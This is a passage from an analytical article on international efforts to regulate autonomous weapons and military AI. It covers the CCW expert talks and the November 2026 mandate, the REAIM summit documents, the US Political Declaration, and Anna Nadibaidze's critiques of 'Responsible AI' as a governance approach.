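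Support for negotiating on the basis of this draft grew quickly. Brazil spoke for 42 countries in September 2025, and the number had passed 70 by 2026, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Much of the increase came in one week in March, when a group of African states joined (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). In the same week, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

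The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the chair's summary in the UN transcript, the agreed elements describe what an autonomous weapon is and affirm that humanitarian law applies. They also cover control and human judgement, accountability, and reducing risks throughout a weapon's life.

The description of the weapons has changed since 2023. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, provisionally describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A weapon whose operator can switch it off could still fit this description, so it is much wider than China's five features. After the September session, Italy called the agreed description broad enough to refine in later negotiations, and China welcomed the report. China's definition may therefore be less of an obstacle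 than it was, although accepting a description in a non-binding report is a small concession.

The experts agreed on less about human control than many governments wanted. Three days before the report was adopted, a draft paragraph listed what control should involve, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The list included limits on targets, time, area and the number of attacks. Under the draft, only a human could change the system's targets and mission, and people had to be able to deactivate it. Human Rights Watch urged governments to keep these points and to add the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

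At the preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had forced last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. France listed subjects that still needed work, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, one of the points Human Rights Watch had wanted to keep. The US delegate praised the group's work on "control and human judgment", a phrase in which "human" describes only "judgment".

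France also said that the report confirmed the two-tier approach by including both prohibitions and regulations. That is progress for a proposal that 70 states supported in a joint statement in 2022. But the approach adds little if the prohibitions cover only weapons that are already illegal, and the draft that Human Rights Watch reviewed did not prohibit weapons that target people, a ban the ICRC considers essential.

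The consensus rule limited what the agreement could contain but did not prevent agreement, though readers of the 2023 article might have expected it to. Russia welcomed the report but said in the same speech that its position was unchanged and that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions.

### The November decision and Nadibaidze's forecast

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Deen reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) that Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments in a video message to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026),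 which summarises a Guardian report.

Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Russian procedural demands had also slowed the talks in 2022. After a night of argument over a few words, the conference agreed to develop new rules within two years. Under the mandate, states are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

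The result was weak, but it went further than earlier mandates. In 2021 the parties told the experts to work on "possible measures", and in 2023 on the elements of an instrument. Now the experts are to produce the instrument itself. The parties kept the consensus rule each time, so in 2028 Russia or the United States will be able to block a binding text as easily as in 2026. The CCW last added restrictions on a type of weapon in the mid-1990s.

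In summer 2025, Nadibaidze called the chance of a new binding instrument "slim" unless a limited group of states adopted one. She told Project Ploughshares that this group might consist of states that already supported prohibitions or restrictions. She said they might work through the General Assembly, but that negotiations could take some years, judging by the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

The November decision fits the first part of this forecast but is only a weak test of it, because she gave neither a probability nor a date, and opposition from Russia and the United States was easy to foresee. The more interesting part, about a restricted group, remains untested. Her estimate of the time seems reasonable and may be optimistic. Governments finished the text of the nuclear ban in July 2017, within seven months of the Assembly's vote to negotiate, but its supporters had spent years building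 a coalition before the vote, and the treaty entered into force only in January 2021.

In response to the Geneva result, some observers and former military officials said states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW, The News International reported. The new mandate makes this harder for now, because governments that prefer Geneva can reasonably ask to see what two more years produce. If the seven leading states want to move sooner, they could propose an Assembly resolution to open negotiations. The vote would show how many of the roughly 100 supporters of binding rules would accept a treaty without the major powers.

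## What do the REAIM summits and the US Political Declaration achieve?

Voluntary texts on military AI have come much faster than UN rules. Governments issued four between February 2023 and February 2026. These texts call on armed forces to test their systems, train the people who use them and keep humans responsible for the results. They also cover decision-support software, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out. But none sets a minimum for human control, and neither the United States nor China endorsed the latest. Nadibaidze called such measures insufficient in 2023 and was still criticising them in 2025, although by then she thought them the more realistic prospect in the short term.

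### What the texts ask of armed forces

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists ten measures, most of which concern how a defence ministry manages its technology. States should carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, and take steps against unintended bias. They should give each system a well-defined use, test it for that use throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves unexpectedly. People who use AI or approve its use should have enough training to judge its output and resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

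States that endorse the declaration pledge to implement these measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about their progress. The declaration does not ban any weapons or create a body to check compliance. Developers must keep documentation that auditors can examine, but those auditors may all work for the same defence ministry. Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and each government decides what is appropriate.

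A state that took the declaration seriously would train the air-defence operator in the earlier example to question the system, test the system rigorously and make sure that someone could switch it off. But it could still give the operator only 18 seconds to veto a launch and let the system fire unless someone objects, because none of the ten measures deals with the time limit or the default.

The REAIM documents have become more specific over time. The 2023 Call to Action appealed in general terms for responsible development, deployment and use, according to the Government of the Netherlands' summary. The Blueprint for Action, from Seoul in 2024, strongly emphasised human oversight, according to The Japan Times. For 2026, the organisers wanted "concrete, practical, and realistic steps", as quoted in Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026).

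REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, the document that came out of that summit, recommends that armed forces keep audit trails, report incidents, and limit each system to the uses they have tested it for. It also recommends that personnel help develop and test a system, then have a structured period to get used to it before they use it in operations. After an accident, digital forensics and a formal review could help establish who was responsible. Governments might also arrange crisis communications with one another and, "where consistent with national security", exchange information on their national policies.

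*Pathways to Action* also recommends that decision-support systems "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the degree of human involvement depend on factors such as the task, the setting, and the operator's training and fatigue. Including fatigue is useful, because an officer at the end of a night shift may approve a recommendation they would have questioned at the start. But the paper doesn't explain how to turn these factors into a requirement. The whole document invites action rather than requiring it, and many of its recommendations are things to "consider" or "encourage".

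### Who has endorsed them

| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 55 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 40 three weeks later | No | No |

In Seoul, 60 of the 96 countries present, or about 62 per cent, endorsed the document. In A Coruña, 35 of 85 did so at the summit, according to Pandey's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (2026). Five more had joined by 26 February, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS. Those additions raised the share to 47 per cent.

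The endorsers in 2026 included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. If practice sets the standard for human control, as the AutoNorms team argues, Ukraine's endorsement matters more than most, because Ukraine uses new drones in combat every day and will influence that standard more than dozens of states that have no such drones.

Delegates at A Coruña said that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. If so, making voluntary rules more precise over time may reduce the number of countries willing to sign them. Her explanation fits the United States less well, because it had accepted much of the content of *Pathways to Action* three years earlier in the Political Declaration,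 which covers legal reviews, training, testing and safeguards. A change of government and foreign policy more likely explains its refusal.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the governments' position as a "prisoner's dilemma". Each would prefer restraint by all to restraint by none, but fears restraining itself while its adversaries do not. The dilemma affects some measures more than others. An army has its own reasons to test a drone that might otherwise crash or hit its own troops, and loses little if a rival skips the test. But it may give up an advantage if it slows an attack so that an officer can check the target. Voluntary texts are therefore more likely to improve reliability and training than to protect the time and information that human control requires.

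By January 2024, 50 states besides the United States had endorsed the Political Declaration, according to Bode and Nadibaidze's April 2024 essay *Human-machine Interaction in the Military Domain and the Responsible AI Framework*. US support for the declaration is now uncertain. The administration that launched it left office in January 2025, and the next one opposed UN resolutions on military AI that November and later declined to endorse *Pathways to Action*. Neither step withdrew the US endorsement, but the United States now seems unlikely to press other governments to implement the declaration.

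### Nadibaidze's objection to "Responsible AI"

Nadibaidze made her main criticism in March 2023, a month after the Hague summit, in *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain*, an Opinio Juris essay she probably wrote alone. She wrote that participants at the summit agreed that states should use AI responsibly, but not on what this required. Only a few states had published guidelines. She quoted the researchers Vincent Boulanin and Dustin Lewis, who called the concept "more or less an empty shell". A government can therefore define responsible use as whatever it already does.

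Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, promised that the Replicator initiative, a plan to build large numbers of expendable autonomous systems, would remain "steadfast" to the Pentagon's responsible approach. Without a definition of "responsible", an outsider cannot say what would break that promise, even if it was sincere.

Nadibaidze also objected that the term leaves open what kind of rules responsibility calls for. Governments that prefer a national code of conduct can present it as sufficient, and so "appear as though they are doing something" while avoiding legal duties. She cited Tobias Vestner and Juliette François-Blouin, who had found the Call to Action "relatively unspecific regarding concrete measures and prudent in terms of commitment". She noticed that many officials at the summit spoke as if only some states used AI responsibly and their rivals were bound to be irresponsible.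 This makes regulation look like a contest with winners and losers, but she thought binding rules would benefit everyone.

Others at The Hague shared some of these doubts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell asked whether armed forces would use AI responsibly. If not, he said, governments needed to think about policy responses, especially binding international rules. Petter Bedoire, chief technology officer of the Swedish arms manufacturer Saab, wanted more guidance from governments on accountability because humanitarian law "is not precise enough". A manufacturer has commercial reasons to want clear rules, since it has to build the product before a court decides who was at fault.

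Nadibaidze's most serious criticism was that voluntary pledges risk undermining efforts to agree on binding ones. There is little sign of this so far. When she wrote, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states had just issued the Belén Communiqué, which called for a binding instrument on autonomy in weapons. Spain endorsed it that March and still hosted the 2026 REAIM summit. The Netherlands helped found REAIM and also supplied the chair of the Geneva talks, where support for negotiating kept growing while the summits were taking place. When the United States stopped endorsing the summit documents, it did not become more open to a treaty, which suggests that its opposition never depended on having a voluntary alternative.

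The summits may still have had a weaker effect. Some undecided governments might have joined the campaign for a treaty if the summits had not offered them an easier option, but nobody can observe what those governments would have done.

REAIM's vagueness, which Nadibaidze criticised, also had an advantage. She acknowledged that arguments over the definition of autonomy had delayed regulation for years. REAIM avoided those arguments, and both China and the United States endorsed it in 2023. If it had defined responsibility more strictly, at least one of them would probably not have endorsed it.

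### Distributed agency

In their 2024 essay, Bode and Nadibaidze gave the approach more credit. The Geneva talks had concentrated on weapons that act without people, but under the Responsible AI framework governments assume that people and AI will work together in many military tasks, including decision support. Governments also consider a system's whole life, from research to retirement. Bode and Nadibaidze saw this as a step towards recognising the real problem. They also valued the summits for bringing soldiers, companies, researchers and civil society groups together.

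They describe the problem as one of distributed agency. Suppose a program searches surveillance data and gives an officer a list of ten buildings that an enemy may be using to store weapons. The officer rejects four and approves six. Officially, the officer has made every decision. But the program left out an eleventh building because it scored too low. Years earlier, workers had labelled the training images that shaped what the program identifies as a weapons store, and a programmer had set the score a building needed to be listed. The officer did exercise judgement, but only over options that other people and the software had already narrowed down.

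Bode and Nadibaidze argue that a machine can gain agency without the person losing any. Technology makes actions possible, which they call "affordances", but also constrains them. The officer can consider far more buildings in an hour than before, but cannot easily see what the program discarded. Human factors research has also found that interacting with such systems can be a heavy workload.

One risk of this account is that if many people and a machine share a decision, each person may claim that the responsibility lies elsewhere. Bode and Nadibaidze partly guard against this by pointing out that what looks like the machine's agency results from earlier human work that is no longer visible when a soldier uses the system. But they do not say how a court or a commander should divide responsibility among the programmer, the labeller and the officer. *Pathways to Action* later made a start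 on this by recommending clear individual responsibility for the relevant functions throughout a system's life.

Bode and Nadibaidze criticise Responsible AI as a "floating signifier", a term that people can fill with different meanings to suit their interests. The voluntary texts share broad themes such as international law, accountability, human oversight and training, but it remains unclear what form of human-machine interaction is appropriate. In the example, the officer might need five minutes for each building, a list of the rejected candidates, or a second analyst with other sources. The principles do not specify which of these a responsible army must provide.

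The journal article *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* also identifies a gap between high-level principles and the norms that govern actual operations. It adds that those norms depend heavily on context, so responsible use may differ from one operation to another. This supports Bode and Nadibaidze's complaint, but it would also be a problem for a treaty, because a binding duty to keep "appropriate" human control would be just as hard to apply as a voluntary one. Legal force would help most where negotiators could agree on a definite rule, such as a ban on weapons that target people.

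### The case for voluntary rules

Defenders of voluntary rules do not necessarily reject binding ones. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that governments are considering more options than the public argument over a treaty suggests. Blanchard, one of the researchers, explains in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) that some policymakers prefer to build norms step by step. They think a political declaration, or guidance on how existing law applies, can influence behaviour and create a shared understanding on which states may later base new law. Others worry, much as Nadibaidze did in 2023, that a modest result will prevent a stronger one. Blanchard, who also worked with her on AutoPractices, thinks that in the current political climate "something might be better than nothing".

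Speed is the best-supported part of this case. REAIM's participants produced three documents in three years, while the Geneva talks had produced only their 11 Guiding Principles by early 2023. *Navigating the AI frontier* (2025), an article on NATO and the lessons of Ukraine, also concludes that "behavioural steps" are the most feasible in the short term. Speed matters more if practice is already setting a standard, because armed forces' habits may be hard to change if a treaty doesn't arrive until the 2030s.

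Smaller groups can also act before the whole world agrees. One suggestion at the Seoul summit was to regulate military AI region by region, according to *Global powers are grappling with 'responsible' use of military AI*. Nadibaidze had mentioned regional initiatives in 2023 as a way to begin without the major military developers. UNIDIR credits REAIM's regional consultations in 2024 and 2025 with making the international debate relevant to regions and individual countries. However, UNIDIR took part in the summit, and its assessment does not establish whether any armed force has changed its practices.

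There is less evidence so far that voluntary norms prepare the way for law. As RSIS points out, REAIM's co-chairs, the Netherlands and South Korea, sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, which brought the subject to every UN member. But those resolutions are recommendations too. The final report of the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body, provided a better test in September 2025. It recommended a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The governments that drew up *Pathways to Action* took up only two of the commission's five core recommendations, leaving out the nuclear agreement, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts.

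Voluntary texts are also supposed to attract military powers that would refuse a treaty. This was an advantage in 2023, but most of it was gone by 2026. *Pathways to Action* lacks the support of China and the United States, so it has the same gap in membership that critics object to in a treaty among willing states, without a treaty's legal force. It may still reach some governments that would not ratify a treaty, and they can begin to apply it immediately.

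Chang, in *Taming the Terminator*, proposes combining targeted prohibitions with non-binding measures, which would suit different problems. Detailed advice on training or screen design needs frequent revision, which is easier without a treaty, but a government will more readily give up a military advantage if its rivals are legally bound to do the same.

### Nadibaidze's view since 2025

By the summer of 2025, Nadibaidze saw that the debate had moved from global arms control towards Responsible AI. She told Project Ploughshares that principles, standards, best-practice guides and political declarations seemed more realistic in the short term than a new treaty, "especially among likeminded groups of states". The summit in A Coruña fits her point, since the governments that endorsed its document were mostly American allies and partners, and neither superpower endorsed it.

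Nadibaidze's position has changed less since 2023 than it appears. Her earlier essay was about what states should do, and in it she already accepted that political declarations could be good first steps. In 2025 she was answering her interviewer, Branka Marijan, who had asked whether any realistic pathways remained, and she did not say that voluntary measures would be enough. A few months later, in *Map of Practices* (2025), which she prepared with Bode, she wrote that "broad and often ambiguous principles" did not sufficiently address the concerns about reduced human agency.

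Nadibaidze had also contributed a chapter, *Governance of AI in the Military Domain*, to an Oxford University Press series on AI in society, which the Center for War Studies announced in May 2025. The *Map of Practices* cites it, with two other works, to support the point that competing interests and different regulatory positions hinder state-led governance of military AI. Those obstacles affect both voluntary and binding rules, as the summit in A Coruña showed the following February. In March 2026 she looked beyond the military in *Geopolitics of AI Governance*, a Center for War Studies policy brief that she edited with Justinas Lingevicius of Vilnius University. Its seven contributions grew out of a workshop for early-career researchers in Bologna.

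Nadibaidze has continued to take part in the voluntary process while criticising its principles. REAIM (2026) listed her as a speaker on the AutoPractices toolkit at A Coruña, in a panel with Blanchard that Bode moderated. The toolkit supplies some of the detail she had found missing, such as what a screen should show the person approving a target. An armed force could adopt the toolkit without waiting for another summit, and may have to, because the A Coruña summit ended with no indication that there would be a fourth.
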